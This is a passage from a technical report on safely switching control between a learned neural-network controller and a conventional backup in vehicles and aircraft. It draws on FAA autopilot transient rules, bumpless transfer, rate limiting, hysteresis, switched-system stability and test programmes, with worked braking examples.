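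The system must not produce hazardous loads or hazardous deviations from the flight path, even when it malfunctions. This requirement assumes that the pilot starts to correct the problem within a reasonable time.

None of these definitions contains a figure for acceleration or bank angle. During the rulemaking, Transport Canada objected that the reference to injuries was open to interpretation, and wanted to leave the judgement to certification specialists. The FAA kept the reference because its wording came from the agency's guidance on failure conditions (*Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems*, Federal Register, 2006). A minor transient corresponds to a minor failure condition, and a significant transient to a major one. Engineers can therefore assess a transient on the same scale as any other failure effect, though this still takes judgement and, in borderline cases, simulator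 or flight tests.

The FAA's advisory circular *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes one acceptable but not mandatory way to comply with the rule, and some of its advice is stricter than the rule itself. Engaging the autopilot, or disengaging it in normal conditions, should cause no perceptible transient, although a minor one is acceptable while the aircraft is manoeuvring. Disengaging it in normal conditions should also leave no out-of-trim forces that are inconsistent with the manoeuvre.

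The circular also covers aircraft with several autopilots engaged at once, the closest match to a learned function with a backup. Disengaging one autopilot is allowed to cause at most a minor transient, and it shouldn't disturb the others.

The FAA's most useful advice for learned functions is nicknamed "bark before bite". An autopilot can work normally for a long time while holding a large command to one side, perhaps because ice has built up unevenly or one fuel tank is fuller than the other. If it reaches the limit of its authority and disengages, the aircraft may suddenly roll. The FAA therefore recommends an alert while the autopilot is still holding the aircraft steady, so that the pilots can take over before it disengages.

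A learned function could mask a problem in the same way. If a network steers well against a dragging brake, the vehicle's path looks normal until the backup takes over with its steering centred. A monitor can detect the problem before then by checking for a large steering command that persists.

### The accidents behind the rule

The FAA used to certify autopilots as conveniences that reduced workload but left the crew fully responsible for the flight path. Its evaluation criteria mainly covered the effects of autopilot failures, according to the Federal Register (1999). The FAA therefore gave less attention to what a working autopilot might do when pilots engaged, overrode or disconnected it.

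The FAA cited three accidents in the 2006 rule. The one closest to a handover transient occurred on 13 July 1996, when an American Airlines MD-11 was descending on autopilot and the captain told the first officer to slow the descent. The flight recorder shows an immediate pitch upset of 2.3 g followed by more oscillations, and four people were injured. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, recommended that new autopilots be designed to prevent upsets when pilots make manual inputs.

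The deadliest accident was the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in April 1994, which killed 264 people. Conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot contributed to the crash. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) describes it as the airline accident most often cited for raising awareness of mode confusion, in which pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing. In the third accident, in November 1995, an American Airlines MD-80 descended too low on approach, hit trees and landed short of the runway. That accident led to a recommendation for an audible warning when the aircraft banks or pitches beyond the autopilot's command limits.

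These accidents are better evidence for the rule as a whole than for its limits on transients. Two of them mainly concern crews' awareness of what the aircraft or its automation was doing. The FAA also conceded that the changes might not have stopped the earlier events. It judged the rule worth its cost if it prevented seven accidents in 34 years.

A harmful transient doesn't have to be abrupt. Safety recommendation A-92-035 concerns autopilot failures that change the aircraft's attitude so slowly that the crew may not notice until the deviation is large. (The Federal Register attributes the recommendation to the Nagoya accident, but its number dates it to 1992, two years before the crash.) Smoothing a handover so well that nobody feels it also removes the cue that would have alerted a human operator. The rule requires a visual and an audible warning after the autopilot disengages, and a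 smooth handover to a backup needs some equivalent if a person is supposed to supervise the system.

### Applying the limits to a learned function

The rule was written for conventional autopilots rather than learned functions, and it defines acceptable transients partly by what a pilot who is ready to take over can handle. An unmanned aircraft or a driverless delivery robot has no one on board to take over. Its designers can keep the two levels but need to define them by measurable effects, such as the load on the structure, the acceleration of any passengers and the distance left for recovery.

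Suppose the autopilot of a transport aeroplane contains a learned function and its backup. On a plain reading of the rule, passing control between them is switching, which must cause no more than a minor transient in any condition. If the autopilot simply disengaged and left the aircraft to the pilots, a significant transient would be acceptable in non-normal conditions. The rule could therefore require a smoother transition to a working backup than to a surprised human. This is awkward but may be reasonable, since engineers can design the backup's first command but not the pilot's. Under this reading, designers can't claim the looser limit just because the learned function has failed.

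The definition also leaves open what counts as a transient. The backup may brake hard because an obstacle is close. The situation requires that braking, and designers can soften it only if there is enough room. The backup may also brake just as hard on an empty road because its memory is out of date. The switch alone causes that braking, so designers should remove as much of it as they can.

### Matching the backup to the current output

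One way to prevent a step is to make the backup's first command equal the learned function's last command. Control engineers call this *bumpless transfer* and developed it for switching between manual and automatic control and between conventional controllers.

Running the backup in the background keeps its measurements current, but doesn't prevent an abrupt change at the handover if the backup has an integrator. Suppose the backup controls speed, and each second its integrator adds 0.1 m/s² to the commanded acceleration for every 1 m/s of error. If the learned function drives 0.5 m/s slower than the backup's target, the integrator's output grows by 0.05 m/s² every second, because the idle backup can't correct the error. After a minute, the integrator would add 3 m/s² to the command the vehicle receives at the handover.

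The backup therefore has to follow what the actuators are actually doing. *$\mathcal{H}_\infty$ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) describes two controllers running in parallel. One gets as much power as possible from the wind, and the other holds the turbine to a requested output. Changes in the wind can require a switch between them. At each switch, the incoming controller's memory is set so that its hypothetical past inputs and outputs match the real ones as closely as possible.

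For a simple backup, resetting the memory takes one subtraction. Take a speed controller whose command is

u = K_P·e + x

Here e is the target speed minus the actual speed, K_P is a fixed gain, and x is the value stored in the integrator. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, the target is 16 m/s and K_P is 0.5 per second. The first term is then 0.5 × (−4) = −2 m/s². If the learned function has been braking at 1 m/s² and the backup takes over with x at zero, the command jumps from −1 to −2 m/s². To prevent the jump, the switch sets

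x = u_last − K_P·e = −1 − (−2) = +1 m/s²

The backup's first command is then −2 + 1 = −1 m/s², the same as before.

This is a simple case of the method that Cheong and Safonov propose in *Bumpless Transfer for Adaptive Switching Controls* for controllers with more memory. They divide the controller into a slow part, such as an integrator, and a fast part, such as a term that responds to how quickly the error is changing. At the switch, they set the fast part to zero and choose the slow part's value so that the controller's command is continuous. In one simulation, they switched after two seconds from a controller that couldn't stabilise the system to one that could. The command and the system's output both changed smoothly with this reset, whereas without it the command spiked sharply and the output jumped faster than any real machine could move.

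*Improved Bumpless Transfer with Slow-fast Controller Decomposition*, a follow-up by Cheong and Safonov a year later, shows that a continuous output isn't enough to prevent abrupt changes. The simulation included an older method that only prevents a jump at the moment of switching. With that method, the command started from the right value but swung sharply just afterwards, because the fast part of the new controller still held an unsuitable value. An engineer who checks only the first command after a handover would miss this swing.

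Neamtu and Stoica match the command's rate of change as well as its value when switching controllers on a highly manoeuvrable aircraft, which requires two stored values in the new controller. The simplest and most easily verified backups have no memory, so they have nothing to reset. For these, Cheong and Safonov add a stored value that makes up the difference between the two commands at the switch and has no other input. If this value is designed to fade, the backup starts from the learned function's command and gradually returns to its own.

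These methods suit a learned function because they need only its last command and the backup's equations, not an understanding of the network. However, the published evidence is limited to a few simulated systems in which both controllers were conventional and the last command was a reasonable starting point.

If the learned function has failed, its last output may be the worst possible starting point for the backup. Suppose the network in the speed example has wrongly been commanding an acceleration of 3 m/s². The reset sets x to 3 − (−2) = +5 m/s², so the backup also starts by commanding 3 m/s². If the integrator's gain is 0.1 as before, the vehicle accelerates for about another 2.4 seconds and gains another 3 m/s before it begins to slow down. Without the reset, the backup would have braked at 2 m/s² immediately.

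Designers can avoid this by restricting which commands the backup may match. In this case, the backup could match any braking command but treat an acceleration command as zero. Designers also have to include the reset when they calculate the recoverable region, because a region calculated for a backup whose integrator starts at zero doesn't apply to one whose integrator starts at +5 m/s².

### Limiting the rate of change

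A *rate limiter* lets the command change by at most a fixed amount in each control period. If the limit is 5 m/s² per second and the period is 0.1 s, the braking can increase by at most 0.5 m/s² per period, so the vehicle takes one second to go from no braking to 5 m/s². A rate limiter works with any backup and is easy to verify, but the vehicle travels farther while the braking builds up.

In the braking example, the boundary was 48 m for a vehicle that holds 20 m/s until the backup acts, including the 8 m it covers in the 0.4 s before braking starts. If the braking then builds up evenly over 1 s, the vehicle loses only 2.5 m/s in that second and travels 19.17 m. It needs another 17.5² ÷ 10 = 30.63 m to stop. With the initial 8 m, the total is 57.8 m, 9.8 m more than the original boundary.

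For a build-up time T, speed v and full braking b, the extra distance is

vT/2 − bT²/24

as long as the vehicle is still moving when the braking reaches its full strength. The second term is small, so a gradual build-up costs almost as much as braking fully after a delay of half the build-up time.

| Time to build up to 5 m/s² | Extra distance | Boundary at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 48.0 m |
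| 0.2 s | 2.0 m | 50.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 4.9 m | 52.9 m |
| 1 s | 9.8 m | 57.8 m |
| 2 s | 19.2 m | 67.2 m |

If someone adds the limiter late in development to improve comfort and leaves the boundary at 48 m, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 9.9 m/s (36 km/h), even though the monitor and the backup would still pass their original tests.

The direction of the change matters too. If a faulty learned function is accelerating at 3 m/s² when the backup takes over, a limit of 5 m/s² per second keeps the vehicle accelerating for another 0.6 s and delays full braking until 1.6 s after the switch. This moves the boundary from 53.2 m to about 81 m. If the limiter lets the acceleration stop immediately and slows only the build-up of braking, the boundary is 63.6 m. Designers should therefore set separate limits for each direction and restrict changes towards safety only as much as comfort and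 structural strength require.

The limit can also depend on the distance to the nearest obstacle. If glare causes a handover 100 m away, the backup can safely build up its braking over a second. At the 48 m boundary, it must brake fully at once. With a trusted distance measurement, the system can choose the longest build-up that still fits. At 53 m, for example, there are 5 m to spare, enough for a build-up of about half a second. This keeps the boundary at 48 m, and the vehicle brakes abruptly only when it has to. Similarly, the aviation rule for disengagement permits a larger transient in rarer or worse conditions.

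Sometimes the purpose of the backup is to make an abrupt manoeuvre. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they reached their comfort threshold. Engineers concluded from the results that a recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 s to spare. Building up the pull over a second would require the system to start roughly half a second earlier, which uses a third of that window. The pull-up would be gentler, but the system would make more interventions that pilots considered unnecessary.

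Rate limits need particular care when the backup has to stabilise something. A vehicle that brakes more gradually only needs more room to stop. But an upright pendulum falls faster the further it tilts, so a backup that increases its torque too slowly may never bring it back upright. Engineers have to analyse the backup and the limiter together, because the limiter adds delay to the feedback loop, which can make a stable controller unstable.

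### Blending the two outputs

Instead of switching, the system can gradually shift weight from one function to the other:

u = (1 − w)·u_L + w·u_B

The weight w rises from 0 to 1, either over a fixed time or as the vehicle approaches the boundary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* suggests the second method to soften the intervention. The advantage is that the backup already has most of the control when the vehicle reaches the boundary.

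Blending can combine two safe commands into an unsafe one. Suppose a vehicle 2 m wide is heading straight for the centre of an obstacle that is also 2 m wide. The learned function would move the vehicle's centre 2.5 m to the left of its present path, and the backup would move it 2.5 m to the right. Either would clear the obstacle by half a metre, but their average would send the vehicle straight into it. The vehicle has to move at least 2 m sideways to avoid a collision, so a blend avoids one only if one function has at least 90 per cent of the weight.

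Rate limiting and bumpless transfer don't solve this problem. Any steering command that changes smoothly from left to right has to pass through the middle. If the vehicle is far enough from the obstacle, it can still get round on the other side. If it is close, the backup has to continue on the side the learned function chose or stop the vehicle. Designers can give the backup the current manoeuvre as an input, much as ACAS Xu takes its previous advisory into account. But the backup then has to be able to pass safely on either side, which makes it harder to verify.

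Discrete outputs can't be averaged. The only options between "strong left" and "strong right" are weaker turns and no turn, and an aircraft that flies straight may be on course for the collision that both functions were meant to prevent. Designers can instead delay a reversal until it is safe or prohibit it during an avoidance manoeuvre.

The other objection to blending is that it leaves the learned function in partial control after the monitor has rejected it. Zheng and colleagues distinguish a learned controller's capability from its authority, which should depend on the runtime assurance system. Blending removes that authority only gradually. If the learned function is wrongly accelerating at 3 m/s² and the system shifts to the backup over 1 s, the vehicle needs 70.4 m instead of 53.2 m.

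Blending is safe when every mixture of the two commands is safe. If stopping in time requires at least 5 m/s² of braking, and the learned function commands 8 while the backup commands 5, every value between them also stops the vehicle. Engineers should check that every mixture is safe in each region where they want to blend, and that the learned function's command can be trusted for as long as it has any weight. The second condition might hold during a handover for planned maintenance, but it wouldn't during one caused by an implausible output.

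### Filters that change the command as little as possible

A *minimal-change filter* has no moment of handover. Like the backup CBFs described earlier, it replaces an unsafe command from the learned function with the nearest safe one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* calls this active set invariance filtering and describes it as an optimisation problem, solved at every control period:

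minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to a(x)·u + b(x) ≥ 0

The condition comes from a barrier function h(x), which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set.

The paper's example is a car driving towards a wall, and the numbers from the braking example fit it easily. For a vehicle at distance d and speed v that can brake at 5 m/s², a suitable function is h = 10d − v². It equals zero when the vehicle has just enough room to stop. If h may shrink by no more than a fraction k of its value per second, the highest acceleration that the filter allows is

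u_max = k·h / (2v) − 5

At the edge, h is zero and the filter requires full braking. Further away, it permits gentler braking, then constant speed, and eventually acceleration.

The value of k determines how abruptly the filter intervenes. Ignoring delays, a vehicle travelling at a constant 20 m/s with k at 1 per second gets its first correction 60 m from the obstacle. The braking starts at zero and reaches about 3 m/s² a second later. With k at 5 per second, the first correction comes at 44 m, and the braking reaches the same strength in about 0.2 s. The gentler intervention therefore starts 16 m earlier, over a stretch where the learned function could otherwise have kept the vehicle at 20 m/s. The 0.4 s delay adds about another 8 m in either case.

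Filters therefore have the same drawback as rate limits, but in fewer situations. A learned function that slows down early enough never triggers the filter. Filters also need a model of how each command affects the system, and they require more computing than a simple switch.

A filter of this form can't leave the vehicle free to pass on either side. If a single linear condition allows the steering commands for both sides, it also allows every command between them, including straight ahead. The filter therefore has to exclude one side or make the vehicle slow down. This is safer than a blend because the condition rules out the collision, but it may block a manoeuvre that the learned function could have completed.

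Even with a filter, a system that has to guard against lost output or failed perception needs a backup. If the learned function stops producing commands, there is nothing to filter, and another function has to supply them. If glare hides the obstacle from the only camera, the filter can't calculate h. The switch to the backup needs its own limit on the transient.

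## Handing control back without repeated switching

After the backup takes over, the system can either leave it in control or return to the learned function when the trouble has passed. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, report that early Simplex designs disabled the learned function until someone re-enabled it manually, and that few researchers had worked on switching back.

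If the system stays on the backup, engineers have only one handover to verify and passengers feel at most one jolt. Staying there also avoids a likely repeat of the failure, because the network hasn't changed and will probably issue the same dangerous command again in the same situation.

The main reason to return control to the learned function is that the backup usually does the job less well, and many handovers are unnecessary. With the monitor described earlier, which raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average, a learned function that never gets control back has about a 1 in 400 chance of staying in control for a minute. Phan and colleagues add that the backup can be simpler if it only has to keep the system safe, not finish the journey.

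Whether to return control to the learned function should depend partly on why the backup took over. Glare is temporary, but if a camera's lens cracks, a function that depends on that camera should stay off until someone repairs it. The system also doesn't need to decide quickly. Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dynamic Simplex* that the speed of this decision doesn't affect safety, since the backup is already in control.

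### Why one threshold is not enough

The *return condition* is what must hold before the learned function regains control. The obvious choice is the opposite of the condition for switching to the backup, so that both switches use the same threshold.

Sensor noise makes it unworkable to use the same threshold for switching in both directions when the distance is near that threshold. Suppose a vehicle follows a tractor at exactly the switching distance. The distance sensor makes small random errors, so half of its readings fall on each side of the threshold. With ten checks a second, control switches about five times a second. The backup needs 0.3 s to apply the brakes, but three quarters of its turns in control would end within 0.2 s, before it could brake.

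Control can alternate even with perfect sensors, because the backup's braking removes the reason for the handover. In the braking example, the boundary at 20 m/s is 53.2 m from the obstacle. If the vehicle holds its speed during the takeover, it is 47.2 m away when the backup starts to brake. After about 1.9 s, it has slowed to 10.6 m/s and is 18.5 m away, which is the boundary for that speed. A system with a single threshold would now return control to the learned function. If the learned function still hasn't detected the obstacle and holds its speed, the next check fails and the backup takes over again, so the vehicle would brake in repeated bursts as it approached the obstacle.

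### Separate thresholds and minimum times

Lecture slides from TU Delft on switched control call this very fast switching *chattering*. The remedies they give are *hysteresis*, which uses separate thresholds for leaving and returning, and a *dwell time*, which is a minimum time between switches.

With hysteresis, the gap between the thresholds has to exceed the spread of the noise. If readings can be wrong by a metre in either direction, a gap of more than 2 m keeps noise alone from causing repeated switching. Stopping the lurches takes a larger gap. The backup in the braking example would bring the vehicle to rest about 7.2 m from the obstacle, 6.8 m outside the boundary for a stationary vehicle. A gap of 7 m would therefore keep the learned function off until the obstacle moved. That is sensible if the learned function can't detect the obstacle, but it leaves the vehicle stuck if the backup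 can only brake.

Hysteresis can also delay the switch to the backup. In the general form on the TU Delft slides, the system keeps its current controller until another one scores better by a margin, even when the current controller is the learned function. If designers centre a 4 m gap between the two switching thresholds on the 53.2 m boundary, the learned function keeps control until 51.2 m, and in the worst case the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The threshold for switching to the backup should therefore stay at 53.2 m, with the whole gap on the return side, so that the learned function regains control only at 57.2 m.

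A dwell time causes a larger delay if it applies to the learned function. Suppose the learned function must keep control for at least 1 s after each return. With the takeover delay, the backup might not act for 1.3 s, so a safe return at 20 m/s requires 85.7 m of clear road instead of 53.2 m. Designers can avoid the extra delay by allowing a switch to the backup at any time.

A dwell time can do harm even when it applies only to the backup, if the vehicle is somewhere the backup can't keep it safe. Suppose a false alarm triggers a handover 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. If the learned function gets control back after 1 s, the vehicle can still stop with 2.5 m to spare. If it gets control back after 2 s, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. The switching rule is meant to keep the vehicle out of this position, but a monitor that reacts only to glare would not.

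*A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) describes a more flexible version, the *average dwell time*, which allows some switches in quick succession if the others are further apart. Tanwani (2022), in *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions*, gives the limit on the number of switches N between times s and t:

N ≤ N₀ + (t − s)/τ

With N₀ = 4 and τ = 10 s, the system may switch at most six times in any 20 s. It should enforce this limit only by refusing returns to the learned function, and each return should leave at least one switch available for handing control to the backup again.

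### Two stable functions that are unstable together

Repeated switching can do worse than wear out the brakes. Two controllers that each steady a system can drive it out of control when they alternate, even if every switch is perfectly smooth. TalTech's *Stability of Hybrid Systems*, a set of lecture slides, has an example under the heading "Stable + Stable = Unstable". The state x has two components, both zero when the system is on target, and changes at the rate A₁x under one controller and A₂x under the other:

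A₁ = [−1, 10; −100, −1]  A₂ = [−1, 100; −10, −1]

Under either controller alone, the state spirals clockwise towards zero. Starting from (1, 0), the first controller gives

x₁ = e^(−t) cos(31.6t)  x₂ = −3.16 e^(−t) sin(31.6t)

where 31.6 is √(10 × 100) and 3.16 is √(100 ÷ 10). A quarter turn takes π ÷ (2 × 31.6) = 0.0497 s. In that time, e^(−t) falls only to 0.952, so the state arrives at the vertical axis at −3.16 × 0.952 = −3.01. The spiral is stretched vertically, and this quarter turn has carried the state from its narrow side to its wide side.

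The second controller's spiral is stretched horizontally. If it takes over at the vertical axis, the next quarter turn goes from the spiral's narrow axis to its wide one and multiplies the distance from zero by another 3.01.

| Time | Controller since the previous row | State | Distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | None | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0.050 s | First | (0, −3.01) | 3.01 |
| 0.099 s | Second | (−9.05, 0) | 9.05 |
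| 0.149 s | First | (0, 27.2) | 27.2 |
| 0.199 s | Second | (82, 0) | 82 |

After one full turn, the state is 82 times as far from zero as when it started. Either controller alone would have reduced the distance by 18 per cent. If the controllers swapped quarters, each quarter turn would shrink the distance to 0.3 times its previous value. The pair is an extreme teaching example, but the switching depends only on the state, as it does at any fixed boundary, so the distance grows even without noise or a fault.

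Slower switching prevents this instability. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) reviews the general result that individually stable systems remain stable together if the switches are far enough apart. In this example, a turn of length T under either controller multiplies the distance by at most 3.16 e^(−T). That factor is below 1 once T exceeds 1.15 s, about 23 times as long as the quarter turns that caused the instability. For other linear systems, the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives matrix inequalities from which a computer can find a sufficient dwell time, or minimum time between switches. Engineers need the equations of every controller to use these inequalities, and they rarely have usable equations for a neural network.

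Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, proposes a condition that does not depend on elapsed time. Each controller has its own *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the target that never rises while that controller is active. A controller may take over again only if its measure is lower than when it last gave up control. For the first controller above, a suitable measure is 10x₁² + x₂². It equals 9.05 when that controller gives up control at (0, −3.01), but 820 at (−9.05, 0), so the controller may not take over there. If the second controller continues for another quarter turn, the state reaches (0, 2.72), where the measure is 7.4 and the first controller may take over again. Waiting this extra 0.05 s is enough to stop the growth.

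Branicky's proof requires every controller, including the backup, to pass the same test. A safety system must be able to switch to its backup even when the test fails, so it can apply the test only when switching back to the learned function, and the proof's guarantee no longer holds. The test also requires a Lyapunov function for the learned function, which may be as hard to find as the safety proof that designers lacked.

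### Returning at a safe distance

Phan and colleagues propose two return conditions, both stricter than the opposite of the condition for leaving. In the first, the monitor simulates the learned function for a number of steps and returns control only if no new handover would occur. In the second, the state has to be some minimum distance from the switching boundary. (Their printed formula takes the largest distance to any state that would trigger a handover. It should take the smallest.)

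They used the second condition for a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover switches to the backup if the next step would bring it within 0.41 m of an obstacle. It switches back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. To avoid stranding the rover, the backup brakes to a stop, turns to a random safe heading and drives until there is enough space.

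This design also retrains the network while the backup drives. At each step, the network outputs a command that the rover doesn't carry out. A simulation predicts the result, and the training penalises any command that would have triggered a handover. Of 10,000 runs, 456 included a handover, and in those the backup drove for an average of 15.6 s. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points.

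| Retraining updates | Runs that would have needed the backup | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover met. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the results are weak evidence of how the rover would perform in unfamiliar surroundings.

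The team used the look-ahead condition for a simulated artificial pancreas, whose backup turns off the insulin pump. They deliberately undertrained the network. The backup stepped in during 250 of the first 400 runs but in none of the remaining 9,600.

### Planning the return

Luo and colleagues treat the return as a planning problem. Their simulated car has a camera-based neural network as its learned function and a conventional autopilot as its backup. The switch to the backup uses a quick prediction of each controller's speed and collision risk. Before returning, the system simulates many possible futures, including changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults, and scores each choice as

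speed − collision risk − 0.5 × switching penalty

The penalty applies only to switching back, and it grows with the number of switches already made. The car may switch back on main roads and motorways but not at junctions, on roundabouts or during lane changes. Before each switch back, the idle network runs in the background to update its stored information.

The team compared this with a one-way switch and with a two-way switch that looks only one step ahead. They ran each design 30 times on each track.

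| Track | One-way switch | Two-way, one step ahead | Two-way, planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 251 s, 0 failures | 129 s, 2 failures, 4.5 returns | 152 s, 1 failure, 2.4 returns |
| Suburb | 30 failures | 108 s, 0 failures, 1.5 returns | 111 s, 0 failures, 0.7 returns |
| Motorway | 565 s, 1 failure | 427 s, 1 failure, 4.7 returns | 362 s, 0 failures, 3.0 returns |
| Tunnel and city | 146 s, 0 failures | 117 s, 0 failures, 2.4 returns | 106 s, 0 failures, 1.5 returns |

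The times are medians, and the returns are averages per run. Planning cut the number of returns by a third to a half. Staying with the backup is not always safe, since on the suburban track the autopilot failed in all 30 runs even on its own.

The difference between the two-way designs was much larger when the team permanently blocked the central camera. The one-step design failed in 33 of 120 runs and the planned one in 6. Both still returned to the camera-based network several times per run on most tracks. A simple rule against returning with a blocked camera would have prevented these returns, but all 6 failures of the planned design were on the suburban track, where staying on the autopilot would have failed too.

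Planning took an average of 0.94 s on a powerful desktop computer. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their data-driven method can't be verified, so it needs a separately proven rule for switching to the backup.

### Reducing the number of handovers

The third design has no separate return threshold. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025), the monitor checks every command from the learned function and applies it if it would keep the system in the known recoverable region. Otherwise, the backup acts for that control cycle, and the learned function can regain control in the next.

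The design avoids handovers by enlarging the region in which the learned function may run, since regions calculated in advance are usually too small. When the learned function is about to leave the region, the system tries to prove that the backup could cope from the next state. If the proof succeeds, the learned function stays in control and the system stores the result.

In a test with a simulated racing car, 2,945 proofs succeeded and the backup acted in only 123 of 15,000 control cycles. When each proof covered a larger block of states, the number of successful proofs fell to 803, but more attempts failed and the backup acted in 268 cycles. Each proof took less than a second on a desktop computer. A system that can't wait that long can switch to the backup and finish the proof later.

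Enlarging the region doesn't prevent repeated switching where the limit is real. Maderbacher and colleagues also simulated two connected water tanks with a controller that kept the inflow high. Once the tanks were nearly full, control switched rapidly between that controller and the backup. The water stayed within its limits, so the safety proof held, but the switching might have worn out a real valve. They leave fine-tuning the return of control to future work.

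### When the learned function has changed

Retraining the learned function makes handing control back to it more useful, but it is then no longer the function that engineers tested. Whether the old boundary still applies depends on how they set it.

As in the ASTM approach, retraining doesn't affect a boundary based only on what the backup can recover from. The rover's threshold for leaving depends on its braking distance, so it was as valid after 71,000 updates as before. The proofs in the adaptive design also concern the backup. A new learned function may visit states that the system hasn't yet proved safe, which requires more proofs and handovers at first but doesn't reduce safety.

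Predictions of the learned function's behaviour can go out of date when the network is retrained. Phan and colleagues' look-ahead test has to simulate the latest version of the network, because the old version might have steered away from an obstacle that the new one approaches. Luo and colleagues trained their predictions of speed and collision risk on 164 hours of simulated driving with two controllers. Those predictions might be wrong for a retrained network, and the planner could return control too early.

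A boundary based on the network's weaknesses needs new tests after retraining, because retraining can fix one weakness and introduce another. In a mild case of this, the rover's network needed the backup less often after 20,000 updates, but more of its runs timed out.

The simplest precaution is to return control to the old, tested version and retrain a copy in the background. Engineers can repeat the boundary tests on the copy before it replaces the old version. Aviation designers may have to take this approach, since the first issue of ED-324 would exclude models that keep learning in service.

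## Testing the switch and judging the evidence

Ordinary testing produces too few handovers to test the switch, because a good monitor rarely triggers one. The handovers it does trigger come mostly in conditions that already look suspicious, but in service a false alarm can come at any moment, including when a car is halfway past a parked van. Engineers therefore have to force handovers during testing and treat the switch as a function with its own specification.

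### The test programme

| Test | What engineers measure | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Forced switches throughout the operating domain | The smallest gap to any obstacle, with and without the switch | The vehicle stays safe without the switch and crashes with it |
| Dense tests on both sides of the boundary | When the monitor switches, and how much room remains once the backup has finished | The monitor acts late, or the vehicle can't recover from a state that the calculation lists as recoverable |
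| Added delay and stale data | How much extra delay the handover tolerates, and the error in the backup's first commands | The tolerance is smaller than the design assumes, or the backup uses old data and nothing flags it |
| Switches during demanding manoeuvres | Peak acceleration, deviation from the path, and how close the actuators come to their limits | The transient exceeds the limit for that condition |
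| Switches in both directions | The number of switches per minute, and the backup's performance just after a return | Control alternates, or the backup can't cope with a failure that follows a return |

In simulation, engineers can save the complete state of a run and restart it twice from that point, once with the learned function in control and once with the backup. Any difference in outcome beyond random variation comes from the switch. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, used this method on simulated robot arms controlled by two learned models. They tried interventions throughout each run, not only when a monitor raised an alarm, and simulated 128,340 continuations in all. They also checked that a restored run with no added noise repeated the original, as any team using this method should.

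Their results show why the response to an alarm needs testing as well as the alarm. In one set of 66 failed runs, 14 contained a moment from which the robot had at least an even chance of success if the model carried on. With a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses and backs off before the model resumes, the number rose to 33. In other conditions, the same kind of script made recovery less likely. These figures don't apply to vehicles, because the script returns control to the same model, not to an independent backup, and because failure here means an unfinished task.

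A harmful forced switch isn't always a defect. In the braking example, a handover at 20 m/s and 40 m from the obstacle is certain to end in a crash. That result is acceptable only if something reliably keeps the vehicle out of that state. For every failed test, the report should record whether the vehicle could reach the tested state in service.

Tests near the boundary can be misleading if they use the real learned function, because it usually behaves well. Suppose a mistake has put the boundary at 50 m instead of 53.2 m. If the learned function holds 20 m/s until the backup brakes, the vehicle stops with 2 m to spare and the test passes. Engineers should replace the learned function with a stand-in that behaves as badly as the calculation allows. If the stand-in accelerates at 3 m/s², the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 5.6 m/s and the mistake is obvious. Tests closer to the obstacle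 are useful too. If the vehicle still recovers from 45 m with the stand-in, the brakes are better than the model assumes or the test isn't working.

Delay tests can check the model in the same way. The boundary formula predicts that each extra 0.1 s of delay at 20 m/s moves the boundary out by about 3.4 m. If the measured boundary moves by 6 m, the model is missing something, perhaps a slow brake actuator. To test stale data, engineers can freeze the backup's distance reading for half a second before the handover, which makes the reading 10 m too long at 20 m/s. They then check whether the backup rejects the reading or brakes too gently.

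The FAA's circular on flight guidance systems offers a model for tests during demanding manoeuvres. The FAA advises testers to insert failures under the most critical flight conditions, which can depend on weight, centre of gravity, flap setting, altitude and speed. If the aircraft has autothrust, they should test with it on or off, whichever is worse. They should record values such as acceleration, airspeed, height, pitch, roll and whether the autopilot is engaged, using instruments that don't affect the system.

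The flight programme should include turbulence, but the FAA leaves severe turbulence to simulators. The FAA also doesn't require flight tests of failure conditions that the applicant expects to occur less than once in 10 million flight hours. That exemption is hard to use for a learned function, because test data alone can't show that a failure is that rare.

If a pilot is the last backup, the tests have to include human delay. The FAA assumes that pilots start to recover three seconds after they recognise a problem in cruise, and one second after they recognise one during manoeuvres and approaches. Recognising a sudden failure normally takes at least a second. A test in cruise should therefore let a sudden failure develop for about four seconds before anyone intervenes.

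The hardest test of returning control to the learned function is to make it fail immediately afterwards. Engineers can do this and check that the backup still has room to recover. They should also hold the vehicle near the return threshold for several minutes, with realistic sensor noise, and count how many times control switches.

### Weighing missed failures against harmful switches

The results of these tests feed into a simple estimate of risk:

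harm per hour = u × m + s × h

Here u is the number of times per hour that the learned function behaves unsafely, m is the chance that the monitor misses it, s is the number of switches per hour, and h is the chance that a switch does harm.

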